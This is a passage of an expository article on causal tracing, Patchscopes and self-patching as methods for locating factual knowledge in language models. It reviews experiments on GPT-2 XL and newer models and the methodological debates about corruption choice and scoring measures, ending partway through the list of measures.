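# Causal tracing, Patchscopes and self-patching: three methods for locating factual knowledge in language models

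## What does it mean to locate a fact inside a language model?

Causal tracing, Patchscopes and self-patching are methods for studying how a language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, stores and uses factual knowledge. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain a network's outputs by analyzing the computation that produces them. In all three methods, a researcher copies a vector of numbers from one point in a model's computation, writes it over the vector at another point, and checks how this affects the output.

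*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced causal tracing, opens with the question, "Where does a large language model store its facts?" The word "where" is ambiguous. It could refer to some of the model's trained parameters or to a moment in its processing of a particular sentence. Information can also be present in either place without affecting the output.

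### From the prompt to "Seattle"

Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model with the relevant fact should continue with "Seattle". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Models split text differently, and *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum". For simplicity, this example treats each word as one token, so the prompt has eight positions, with "Needle" at position 3 and "of" at position 8.

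The model turns each token into a vector (its embedding plus a vector that marks its position) and passes the eight vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at a given position after a given layer is called a hidden state. GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model on which Meng and colleagues ran their main experiments, has 48 layers, so even this short prompt produces 8 × 48 = 384 hidden states. They form a grid, with positions along one side and layers along the other. Locating a fact in the hidden states means picking out cells of this grid.

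Each layer changes a hidden state by adding to it:

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

Here h(i, l) is the hidden state at position i after layer l, a(i, l) is what the layer's attention adds, and m(i, l) is what its MLP (multilayer perceptron) adds. The running sum at a position is called the residual stream. Each layer adds to this sum rather than replacing it, so the state after layer 15 still contains the contributions of layers 1 to 14, except any that a later layer has cancelled. A result about the hidden state at layer 15 therefore concerns the combined contributions of everything up to and including that layer.

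Attention copies information between positions. It computes a(i, l) from the states h(1, l−1) to h(i, l−1), so position i receives information only from itself and earlier positions. At "Needle", the model therefore has no access to the later word "city", and any information the layers add about the tower there is the same whether the rest of the prompt is about its city, its architect or its height.

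The MLP works on one position at a time, using two matrices of trained weights:

m(i, l) = W₂ σ(W₁ γ(h(i, l−1) + a(i, l)))

The function γ rescales the vector, and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common reading of this formula as a memory. In this reading, the first matrix holds pattern detectors, and when a pattern occurs in the incoming vector, the MLP adds a matching vector from the second matrix to the residual stream. If this is right, an MLP could store a fact as a detector for the Space Needle paired with a vector that raises the score of "Seattle".

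The next word depends on the last position alone. The model multiplies h(8, 48) by an unembedding matrix W_U, which gives one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p = softmax(W_U h(8, 48))

Information about the tower can get from position 3 into this formula only through attention. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, summarize the usual account of how this happens. Early attention layers gather information from a multi-token name into its last token, MLPs then add attributes of the named thing at that position, and finally the last position of the prompt extracts the requested attribute. Causal tracing supplied part of the evidence for this account, so it would be circular to assume the account when evaluating causal tracing.

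### Stored, present, readable, used

Researchers usually write a fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object, here (Space Needle, city, Seattle). The prompt supplies the subject and the relation, and the experimenter checks whether the model produces the object. The self-patching paper, *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026), uses the same form for facts taught to models by further training. For example, (MRE11, ppi, ATRX) means that the protein MRE11 interacts with the protein ATRX. An experiment always tests a particular wording of a fact, and the triplet is a way to keep track of which fact is being tested.

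Now suppose that someone places the city of the Space Needle "in layer 17". That could be any of four claims:

- Stored: certain weights in layer 17 hold the fact.
- Present: the hidden state at some position after layer 17 contains the information.
- Readable: some specified procedure can extract "Seattle" from that hidden state.
- Used: the model's answer depends on the information being in that hidden state.

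Storage is a claim about weights, which stay the same for every prompt after training. The other three concern hidden states, which the model computes afresh for each prompt. Outside the study of language models, *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation, similarly distinguishes between states that carry information, states that carry it in a usable format, and states that a system actually uses.

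Saying that a fact is present in a hidden state is a weak claim. In the loosest sense that Baker and colleagues describe, a state carries information about something whenever the two are statistically dependent. The name "Space Needle" already determines the city, so any hidden state from which one could identify the tower carries "Seattle" in this sense. This holds even if no layer has yet added anything about cities, because a reader with an atlas could supply the rest. Researchers usually want a state from which a reader that does not already have the fact can recover the city, so whether a state qualifies depends on the reader.

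The retina is an example from biology. Its output contains the identity of the object in view, but a simple linear decoder can extract that identity only after further processing. Language models allow a cleaner demonstration, because a researcher can replace the component that reads the hidden states without changing the states themselves. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) did this with checkpoints saved during the training of Pythia, a family of open models. At training step 512, a classifier could tell from the hidden states of Pythia-6.9B whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, although the model's own output did not yet express the difference. A second test used Wikipedia text in nine languages and the smaller Pythia-1B at step 256. Replacing the model's unembedding matrix with the one from step 1000 reduced its next-token prediction loss by 1.50 nats, a large drop, even though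 the hidden states going into the matrix were the same.

A wrong answer is poor evidence that the information is missing from the model. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a simple example. Suppose the right answer Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of Z − 2. The second score is then −2 or −1, always below 0, so the model always picks answer 0 and is wrong half the time. Yet adding 2 to the second score recovers Z exactly.

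A model may not use information that can be decoded from its hidden states. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied small transformers on sequences of nested brackets, a task for which the correct procedure is known. Classifiers could recover three variables from the models: the depth of nesting, the distance between brackets in the nested structure, and the bracket at the top of the stack (the one that has to close next). Removing the directions in the hidden states that encoded depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking the attention link to the top-of-stack bracket ruined it. The interventions differ in kind, so their effects are not exactly comparable, but the near-zero effect for depth and distance itself suggests that the models made little use of those directions.

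The opposite mismatch can also occur. In transformers that count objects in images, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that a classifier could read the count accurately from final-layer hidden states, but replacing those states no longer changed the prediction. In the middle layers, replacing the states at the objects' positions did change the prediction, although classifiers recovered little about the count from them. The bracket and image-counting results don't show how often this happens with facts in a large language model, but they show that neither use nor readability can be assumed from the other.

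*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls for a further distinction between causal relevance and causal role. If changing the state at "Needle" changes the answer, the state is causally relevant. That may be because it carries "Seattle", because it carries the identity of the tower and later layers look up the city, or because it triggers some other process. An intervention that measures only whether the answer changes cannot distinguish these possibilities.

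Where facts are stored is the least settled of the four, and recent evidence is mixed. Hochman and colleagues took prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and passed the name's hidden states through only a few chosen layers, while the layers in between received hidden states from a run about someone else. They looked for sets of layers that gave the right answer only if every layer in the set was kept. In LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, most of these sets had more than one layer, the layers were often not consecutive, and for most facts at least one other set also worked. They conclude that a fact is spread over the weights of several layers. That conclusion takes an extra inference, because they intervened on hidden states. They grant that a layer in such a set may be extracting the fact, preparing the state for extraction, or reformatting what another layer extracted.

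*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026), however, reports single MLP neurons in Qwen2.5-7B that respond to one particular person or place. Suppressing such a neuron stopped the model from recalling facts about that entity, and activating it was often sufficient for the model to recall them. The effect was weaker in other model families. The two findings may be compatible, because a single neuron could give access to facts stored elsewhere. The paper itself calls these neurons "access points".

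### Probing and the logit lens

Work on newer techniques for reading hidden states often refers to two older ones. One is the probe, a small classifier, typically linear, that a researcher trains to predict some property from hidden states. If the probe does well on new examples, the hidden states contain information about the property. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the weaknesses of this method. A flexible probe may memorize the task by itself, and even a probe that does detect the property in the hidden states doesn't show whether the model uses it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats the second weakness as well established.

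The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own unembedding matrix to the hidden state at a layer l before the last, computing softmax(W_U h(i, l)). This gives the next-token probabilities that would result if the remaining layers did nothing. Lincroft and colleagues warn that a token ranked first at layer 10 may no longer be a top prediction at the last layer, and that later layers may rely on information that never appears as a top-ranked token.

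### Patching and where it came from

Probing and the logit lens only read a model's hidden states, while patching changes them. During a run of the model, the researcher overwrites a hidden state with one saved from another run or another layer, then lets the computation continue. *PatchLens*, a browser tool for people without a background in machine learning, gives an example using a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. The logit lens applied to the layer-20 state at "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. Copying that state into the same layer of a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of" changes the model's prediction from "Rome" to "Paris". The logit lens gives the country, but the remaining layers produce the city because they are processing a prompt that ends in "the city of".

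The parts of a model that patching can locate depend on how the two prompts differ. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in states from "The Louvre is in" finds the parts that deal with the landmark. Patching in states from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" finds the parts that deal with the language of the prompt, and may not affect recall of the fact. Patching between a prompt for the Colosseum's city and a prompt for its country would find the parts that select which attribute to recall.

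The reasoning behind patching comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first published in 2001, uses the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. To isolate the part of the drug's effect that comes through aspirin, Pearl imagines withholding the drug while giving each patient as much aspirin as that patient would have taken under treatment. This is mostly hypothetical for real patients, since nobody can observe the same person both treated and untreated, but it is easy with a language model because a researcher can run the same prompt as often as necessary.

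In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to gender bias in language models, with neurons as the mediators. In their worked example, after "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. The change in the ratio is the total effect of changing the word. To find the indirect effect of a single neuron, they left "nurse" in the prompt, set that neuron to the value it takes when the word is "man", and measured how far the ratio moved. This is effectively a patch. They did the same with attention heads, the parallel units that make up each layer's attention. In the smallest standard GPT-2 model, intervening on ten of the 144 heads was enough to match the effect of intervening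 on all of them.

Meng and colleagues then applied mediation analysis to facts. They corrupted the subject with noise, restored hidden states one at a time, and called the procedure causal tracing. The name has caused some confusion. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, treat "causal tracing" and "activation patching" as synonyms. Heimersheim and Nanda note that some authors use "causal tracing" only for the procedure with noise, while others use it for any patch from a clean run into a corrupted one, and they recommend dropping the term. It is still useful in the narrow sense, as the name of one of several patching methods.

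Patching one site at a time misses some differences in how components jointly determine an output. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much it misses for one class of mathematical hypotheses about these joint effects. Under the paper's assumptions, single-site patching cannot detect 30.0% of the dimensions along which such hypotheses can vary when there are two sites, and 71.4% when there are five. These percentages apply to that class of functions, not to GPT-2 or any other real model. However, the share grows quickly with the number of sites, and real models have a great many sites.

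### One notation for three methods

Every patch has a source and a target. The source is a prompt P, a position i and a layer l, which together pick out the hidden state to copy. The target is a prompt P′, a position i′ and a layer l′, which pick out the hidden state to overwrite. A patch is then the replacement

h(P′, i′, l′) ← h(P, i, l)

after which the model carries on as usual from layer l′. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, use nearly this notation, and show that several older techniques fit it. The logit lens, for instance, amounts to moving a hidden state straight to the last layer. The three methods differ in which of the coordinates they change.

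| Method | Target prompt P′ | Target position i′ | Target layer l′ | What the researcher checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | The source prompt with its subject corrupted | Same as source | Same as source | Whether the right answer comes back |
| Patchscope | A different prompt, written to draw out information | A chosen token in the new prompt | Same or different | What text the model produces |
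| Self-patching | Usually the same prompt | The same entity's tokens | Any layer, usually a different one | Whether a failed answer becomes correct |

Causal tracing restores a hidden state to the same layer and token position it came from, so later layers receive it where they normally would. Patchscopes lack this safeguard but produce readable text. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the layers after the patch can add information of their own. A correct description therefore shows that the model can decode something from the state with the help of those layers, but does not guarantee that the state held all the information in the description.

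Self-patching moves a hidden state to a depth where the model did not produce it, which makes a changed answer harder to interpret. However, it can be applied to questions that the model gets wrong, which Dai and colleagues wanted to study. Causal tracing is unsuitable for these questions because it takes its clean hidden states from a run in which the model gets the fact right.

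## How does causal tracing work, and what did it find?

Causal tracing corrupts the subject of a prompt that the model completes correctly, then restores one hidden state at a time. Doing this for every hidden state shows where in the model the answer depends on information about the subject.

### The three runs

Meng and colleagues use three kinds of run on each prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally. The researcher saves every hidden state h(i, l) and records the probability P[o] of the correct object o.
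2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject tokens before the first layer. The noise comes from a Gaussian distribution whose standard deviation is three times that of the model's token embeddings. All other tokens keep their embeddings. The probability of the correct object falls to P\*[o].
3. In the corrupted run with restoration, the input has the same noise, but the researcher overwrites the hidden state at one position i and one layer l with the saved clean state. Everything after that point runs as usual, on a mixture of one clean state and many corrupted ones. This gives a third probability, P\*[o; clean h(i, l)].

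The results come down to two differences:

TE = P[o] − P\*[o]

IE(i, l) = P\*[o; clean h(i, l)] − P\*[o]

The total effect (TE) is how much the noise lowers the probability of the correct answer. The indirect effect (IE) is how much restoring a single state raises that probability while the noise is still present.

For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports a probability for "Seattle" of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, so the total effect is 0.922. If restoring one middle-layer state at the end of "Needle" raised the probability to 0.6, a hypothetical figure, that state's indirect effect would be 0.6 − 0.001 = 0.599, or 65% of the total effect. Hase and colleagues use this ratio in their analysis because it puts facts on a common scale, with 0 for no recovery and 1 for full recovery.

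A full trace takes a lot of compute. The example prompt has nine tokens, because the tokenizer splits "Needle" in two, and GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so one trace requires 432 restored runs. Meng and colleagues repeated each trace with ten samples of noise, for a total of 4,320 restored runs per fact, and they also traced MLP and attention outputs. Starting each restored run at the patched layer saves some computation, since the layers below it are the same as in the corrupted run. Even so, the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes such causal methods as rigorous but computationally intensive.

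The experiment's design fixes some of the map's values in advance, so the interesting values are the remaining ones. Tokens before the subject have the same hidden states in the clean and corrupted runs, because information only flows forward through the text, so restoring them does nothing. The model computes its prediction from the last layer's state at the last token alone, so restoring that state always brings back the full clean probability, and restoring the last layer's state at any other token has no effect.

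### The results for GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues averaged traces over 1,000 prompts from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements they built for the same paper. They used only facts for which GPT-2 XL named the correct object. The object's average probability was 27.0% in the clean runs, much lower than in the Space Needle example, and 8.47% in the corrupted runs. They report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

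| Restored vectors | Where the effect was measured | Average indirect effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Last subject token, layer 15 | 8.7 |
| MLP outputs of ten layers | Last subject token, around layer 17 | 6.6 |
| Attention outputs of ten layers | Last subject token | 1.6 |
| Attention outputs of ten layers | Last token of the prompt, around layer 32 | About 8.0 |

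Restoring one vector out of several hundred recovers a little under half of the lost probability on average. The paper's appendix gives a restored probability of 15.0% at this location, which would be an effect of about 6.5 points, so the exact height of the peak is uncertain. The map also has a strong region in the upper layers at the last token. This "late site" was expected because the prediction comes from there. The new finding was the "early site" at the last subject token, in the middle layers of the network and several tokens before the model produces the answer.

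The figures for MLPs and attention come from a different intervention. Restoring the MLP output of just one layer generally had a negligible effect, because that output is only one term in the residual stream. Meng and colleagues therefore restored the outputs of ten neighboring layers at once, from four below the center to five above it. A peak "at layer 17" refers to layers 13 to 22, and this method can't be used to tell which of them matter. The 6.6 and 1.6 points also aren't shares of the 8.7 points from the single hidden state, because they come from separate experiments.

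The results also vary a good deal between facts, and the effect peaks at different layers for different facts. Choosing the best layer at the last subject token separately for each fact, and restoring only that state, raises the probability to 19.5% on average, an effect of about 11 points. Sometimes the last subject token isn't the important one. For a prompt about the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive states are at "Windows", and the model's answer about the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric doesn't depend on the word "Electric". GPT-2 XL's answer that a musician played the piano appears to come from the word "performing" in the prompt. A correct answer like this involves little recall about the subject, but it is still included in the average.

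The layer that causal tracing identifies can also change with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) traced two facts in GPT-2 XL under different phrasings. "The Space Needle is located in downtown" gave layer 18, and "You can find the Space Needle in downtown" gave layer 14. Three sentences about the Eiffel Tower gave layers 16, 12 and 20. Two examples don't show how common such shifts are, but a shift of eight layers is large if the aim is to find the layer that holds a fact.

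### Severing the MLPs

A high indirect effect at the early site doesn't show whether the state already contains "Seattle" or only identifies the tower, leaving later layers to look up the city.

To separate these possibilities, Meng and colleagues restored a clean hidden state as before, but held the MLP outputs at that token fixed at their values from the corrupted run. The MLPs in later layers could then no longer respond to the clean state, so it could affect the answer only by other routes, mainly through attention from later tokens.

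With the MLPs severed in this way, states in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept nearly all of theirs. This suggests that the low-layer states matter because of what the MLPs later compute from them, and that this computation is complete by the higher layers. The experiment thus narrows the important MLP computation to the middle layers. It also shows that an early clean state has little effect without clean MLP outputs, whereas restoring those outputs shows only that they are enough to recover part of the answer.

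What the MLPs add is less clear. They might add "Seattle", or a broader description of the tower from which attention later derives the city. Severing also combines a clean state with MLP outputs that the model computed from noise, and this mismatch could cause some of the loss.

Meng and colleagues saw no similar gap when they severed attention. But when Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on 100 facts per model in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, they found that attention at the subject does play some part in GPT-2 XL, though a much smaller one than the MLPs. Severing the MLP layers with the most concentrated effects reduced the indirect effect by 70%, and severing the corresponding attention layers reduced it by 31%.

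### The localized-fact hypothesis

Meng and colleagues proposed a mechanism based on these results. Each MLP in the middle layers receives a vector that identifies a subject, and the MLP outputs properties of that subject that the model memorized in training. These outputs add up in the residual stream at the subject's last token. Attention in higher layers then copies the sum to the end of the prompt, where the model uses it to predict the next word.

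Causal tracing places a fact in the MLPs of the middle layers, at the point where the model processes the subject's last token. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* also conjectures that any one of these MLPs could store any given fact equally well.

The traces support the claim about timing better than the claim about storage. They show that GPT-2 XL's answer usually depends on computation at the last subject token up to the middle layers, and that MLPs do much of that computation. But the storage claim is about weights, which these experiments don't change. Meng and colleagues tried to test it by editing MLP weights with a method called ROME, but Hase and colleagues dispute what the success of such edits shows about storage.

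### Attention knockout and the three steps of recall

The hypothesis also doesn't explain how the model retrieves one property of a subject rather than another, such as the tower's city if the state at "Needle" also contains its architect and height. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied this in GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, using about 1,200 CounterFact prompts for each.

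Geva and colleagues mainly used attention knockout. In every attention layer, the model computes a score for each pair of positions, and softmax turns the scores into weights that determine how much one position takes in from another. Setting a score to −∞ makes the weight exactly zero. They did this for the links from the last position to the subject tokens, and separately for its links to the other tokens in the prompt. Knockout tests which links are necessary for the answer, rather than which states are sufficient to restore it, as causal tracing does.

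The researchers blocked nine adjacent layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, because information blocked at a single layer could still cross in a neighboring one. Some information may still have crossed before the first blocked layer. That would make a link look less important than it is, so it doesn't undermine the large effects they found.

Blocking the subject tokens in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, reduced it by 35% to 45%, and this happened in earlier layers. Geva and colleagues combined this ordering with further tests into an account of recall in three steps:

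1. **Enrichment.** Early MLPs add many properties of the subject to the hidden state at its last token.
2. **Relation.** Attention carries information about the relation to the last position of the prompt.
3. **Extraction.** Attention at the last position uses the relation to draw the requested property out of the subject's state.

For the first step, they applied the logit lens to the state at the last subject token and took the 50 highest-ranked words. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the state for "Iron Man" gave words such as "Marvel", "Ultron" and "armor". They then measured the share of these words, excluding common ones, that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose to nearly 50% in the upper layers, compared with 4% for the average of the subject's token embeddings in GPT-2 XL. Cancelling the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers reduced the share by about 88%,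 while cancelling attention output in the same way reduced it by less than 30%. Appearing in a paragraph about a subject is a loose criterion for being one of its properties, and the logit lens is least reliable in early layers, but the difference between MLPs and attention is large.

The test for extraction was whether the vector that attention adds at the last position, when multiplied by the unembedding matrix, ranks the model's final answer first. This happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2 XL, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. The answer's average rank in the subject's own state was about 1,000, so attention selects one property from among many rather than just copying the top-ranked word from one position to another.

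In 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2 XL, an attention head's weights alone linked a subject token to the answer. This conflicts with the hypothesis that MLPs store facts and attention only moves them. Some of the stored knowledge may therefore be in attention.

The subject's state can still contain information about the subject in upper layers where causal tracing finds only a weak effect. In GPT-2 XL, the indirect effect at the last subject token peaks around layer 15 and then fades, but the share of related words that Geva and colleagues measured at the same token keeps rising. Once the information needed for the answer has reached the last position of the prompt, restoring the subject's state comes too late to influence the answer, however much information that state contains.

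### What holds in newer models

Later work has repeated parts of these experiments on models more recent than GPT-2 XL, which dates from 2019, and has generally found the same two sites. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduced the traces and the severing test on Google's Gemma-2-2B, and found that the effects of severing MLPs and severing attention differed most at layers 3 to 10. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found both sites in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They grouped facts by the model's confidence and report that restoration at the early site recovered between 65% and 86% of the lost probability on average.

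Park and Jo also traced two diffusion language models, LLaDA and Dream, which fill in masked words using the text on both sides. In an ordinary language model, the last subject token is the first position with access to the whole name, which could by itself explain why it matters so much. In a diffusion model, every token of the name has access to all the others. The early site was still at the last subject token, though recovery there was only 17% to 53%, so left-to-right processing doesn't seem to fully explain the location. LLaDA is better evidence for this than Dream, which started from the weights of Qwen2.5, an ordinary language model, and could have inherited the pattern.

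*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) compared text models with models that also take images as input. It used attribution patching, which estimates the effects of many patches from gradients, without a separate run for each. It found the same two sites in all the text models examined. Three image-reading models from the LLaVA family, built on some of these text models, had only the late site when the subject appeared in a picture. They were also much worse at recalling facts about things in pictures than their text-only counterparts were at recalling them from names.

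Venhoff and colleagues suggest that the LLaVA models identify the object only in the middle layers, after the MLPs that would supply the facts. They tested this on questions that the text model answered correctly and the image model did not. Copying the text model's early MLP outputs into the image model closed 35% of the gap on average, while copying them to random positions closed 16%. Most of the gap remained, so late recognition is at best part of the explanation. Still, the repair helped to some extent where it should if the three-step account is right.

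The main dispute concerns attention in the earliest layers. Choe and colleagues traced 17 models and found that most of the GPT and Llama models fit the view that MLPs store facts. In the Qwen models and DeepSeek models derived from them, restoring early attention outputs at the last subject token also had a large effect. Cancelling those outputs reduced the number of subject-related words the model produced. Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models store a substantial part of their facts in early attention.

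Their own severing test, however, suggests that MLP layers matter more in Qwen-2.5-1.5B. Severing the attention layers with the most concentrated effects lowered the indirect effect by 8%, while severing the MLP layers lowered it by 84%. They attribute the difference to attention having alternative routes when one layer fails. A simpler possibility is that early attention assembles the name. The model has to combine "Space", "Need" and "le" before any component can look up the tower, and if attention does this in a few layers, interfering with those layers will damage recall even if they store no facts. Meng and colleagues raised a similar idea when they saw stronger early attention effects in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, which have fewer layers than GPT-2 XL. But the number of layers can't be the whole explanation, because Choe and colleagues found no clear attention effect in some other shallow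 models. Park and Jo also saw an additional early attention effect in Qwen2.5-7B, but judged the MLP site to be primary.

The order of the steps has firmer support. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) patched the state at the last token from one prompt into another in four models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. If the state from a prompt about the language of France already carries the relation, patching it into a prompt about France's capital should change the output from "Paris" to "French". Patching in the state from a prompt about Japan's capital tests for the country in the same way. The state carried the relation 10 to 16 layers before it carried the country.

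Agarwal also patched the token that names the country. In early and middle layers, this changed the answer in 90% to 100% of cases, while patching the last token changed it in about 2%. In late layers, the pattern reversed. The information about the country is therefore available at its own token in early layers and reaches the last token in late layers.

Agarwal's results combine prompts about capitals with prompts about past tenses, plurals and opposites. The order may therefore reflect how language models generally apply an operation to a word, rather than anything specific to stored facts. The early site in a causal trace may not be specific to facts either, because tracing only factual prompts can't show whether other prompts produce the same pattern.

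Other recent studies complicate the three-step account. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes work in which several mechanisms contribute to the same answer and their effects add up. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) gives a clear example using facts that change over time, with prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the year affected the answer in two ways. The subject's tokens took in the year in the early-to-middle layers, and their state came to favor that year's team. The last position also attended to the year directly, and MLPs in the upper layers turned this into a preference for the right team.

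The first of these routes fits the idea of enrichment, except that the subject's state depends on the words before it. The original hypothesis does not account for the second route, which relies on MLPs at the end of the prompt. Niwa and colleagues found that most queries used both.

Hochman and colleagues measured how early the subject's state is ready in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They froze the state at a given layer, so that all later layers received the same state, and looked for the first layer at which the model still answered correctly. On average, this was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen, which is early even compared with GPT-2 XL. But the finished state was often not enough by itself. When they supplied only this state to the later layers, and gave the earlier layers states from a prompt about someone else, recall failed in 44.5% of cases in Llama and 56% in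 Qwen. Later tokens apparently also use intermediate versions of the subject's state, so for about half of these facts, it is too simple to say that attention copies a single completed sum at the end.

Many current models replace the single MLP in each layer with a set of alternative MLPs, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. In these models, a fact could be located in a whole layer or in particular experts. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, added noise to the subject in two such models and restored expert outputs at the last token of the prompt. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, one expert out of 128 in layer 44 accounted for 51% of the recovery from that layer. In Mixtral-8x7B, the most promising single expert did worse than other active experts in the same layer, and the recovery depended on the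 pair of experts that the model had selected. Restoring the whole layer worked in both models and did not reveal this difference.

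## How far do the results of causal tracing depend on the choice of corruption and measure?

Meng and colleagues corrupted the subject with random noise, scored each patch by the probability of the right answer, and restored MLP outputs ten layers at a time. Zhang and Nanda tested how much these choices matter. When they swapped in a different subject instead of adding noise, the peak in the middle MLP layers of GPT-2 XL almost disappeared.

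### Noise or a different subject

Gaussian noise turns the embeddings of "Eiffel Tower" into vectors that don't correspond to any word. The alternative, which Zhang and Nanda call symmetric token replacement, is to swap the subject for a similar one. If the clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", the corrupted prompt could be "The Colosseum is in", which has its own answer, "Rome". The two prompts must have the same number of tokens, because a patch copies a state to the same position in the other prompt.

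Zhang and Nanda assembled 145 pairs of factual prompts from the datasets of Meng and colleagues. One pair is about the sports played by Honus Wagner (baseball) and Don Shula (football). Each prompt in a pair served once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one. GPT-2 XL gave the right answers an average probability of 49.0%. Zhang and Nanda restored the MLP outputs at the last subject token, five neighboring layers at a time, once with noise as the corruption and once with swapping.

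The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely visible with swapping, in both probabilities and logits. Peaks were two to five times higher with noise than with swapping across different numbers of layers restored together. GPT-2 large showed a similar difference.

Even so, Zhang and Nanda do not call the noise results illusory or overly inflated. Noise doesn't always give the sharper peak. When they traced addition and subtraction in GPT-J, swapping the numbers gave peaks up to four times sharper than adding noise did. For multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed.

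Part of the gap may come from what each corruption removes. Swapping Wagner for Shula preserves the information that the subject is an American sports figure, so restoring a state can only add back what distinguishes the two men. Noise removes the shared information as well. If the middle MLPs add a lot of information about the kind of thing the subject is, noise should produce a higher peak than swapping, without either result being wrong.

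### Does noise break the model?

Zhang and Nanda suspect another cause, that noise puts the model into states that never occur in normal use. Their evidence comes from a different task, in which GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier research had identified many of the attention heads involved. "Name mover" heads attend to a name and copy it to the output, and "S-inhibition" heads steer them away from the name that occurs twice.

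On clean prompts, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads attended to "John" in the same way. When they added noise to the second "John" instead, the heads put 0.26 of their attention on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John".

Attention would also be divided if the noise had only removed the information about which name occurs twice, so the next test is more informative. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the full preference for "Mary" in the swapped prompts (1.04, where 1 is full recovery), but only about half of it in the noisy prompts (0.49). The noise had apparently disturbed something else that the name movers depend on. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and it concerns copying names rather than recalling facts.

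Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, found a similar contrast in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model that had to pick which of two statements was illogical. After noise was added, the model gave the two answers similar probabilities, while swapping words reversed its preference. They conclude that noise damages the model's understanding of the task, but the model would also be undecided if it had lost only the relevant words.

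The strength of the noise matters too. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the model can sometimes still recover the right answer when the noise is slightly weaker than Meng and colleagues used. Meng and colleagues had also tried uniform noise and noise that matched the mean and covariance of real token embeddings, and both had effects large enough for tracing. These checks show that tracing doesn't depend on one particular noise distribution, but they don't test what happens when a real subject is used instead of noise.

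The results also depend on which words the researcher corrupts. In the name task, corrupting the second "John" revealed at most one of the three name movers, while corrupting the first two names revealed all three with almost every combination of corruption and measure.

### Three ways to score a patch

Let o be the right answer to the clean prompt ("Paris") and o′ the answer to the swapped prompt ("Rome"). Zhang and Nanda compare three measures of a patch's effect:

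- Probability: P_patched(o) − P_corrupted(o)
- Logit difference: (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted), where LD = logit(o) − logit(o′)
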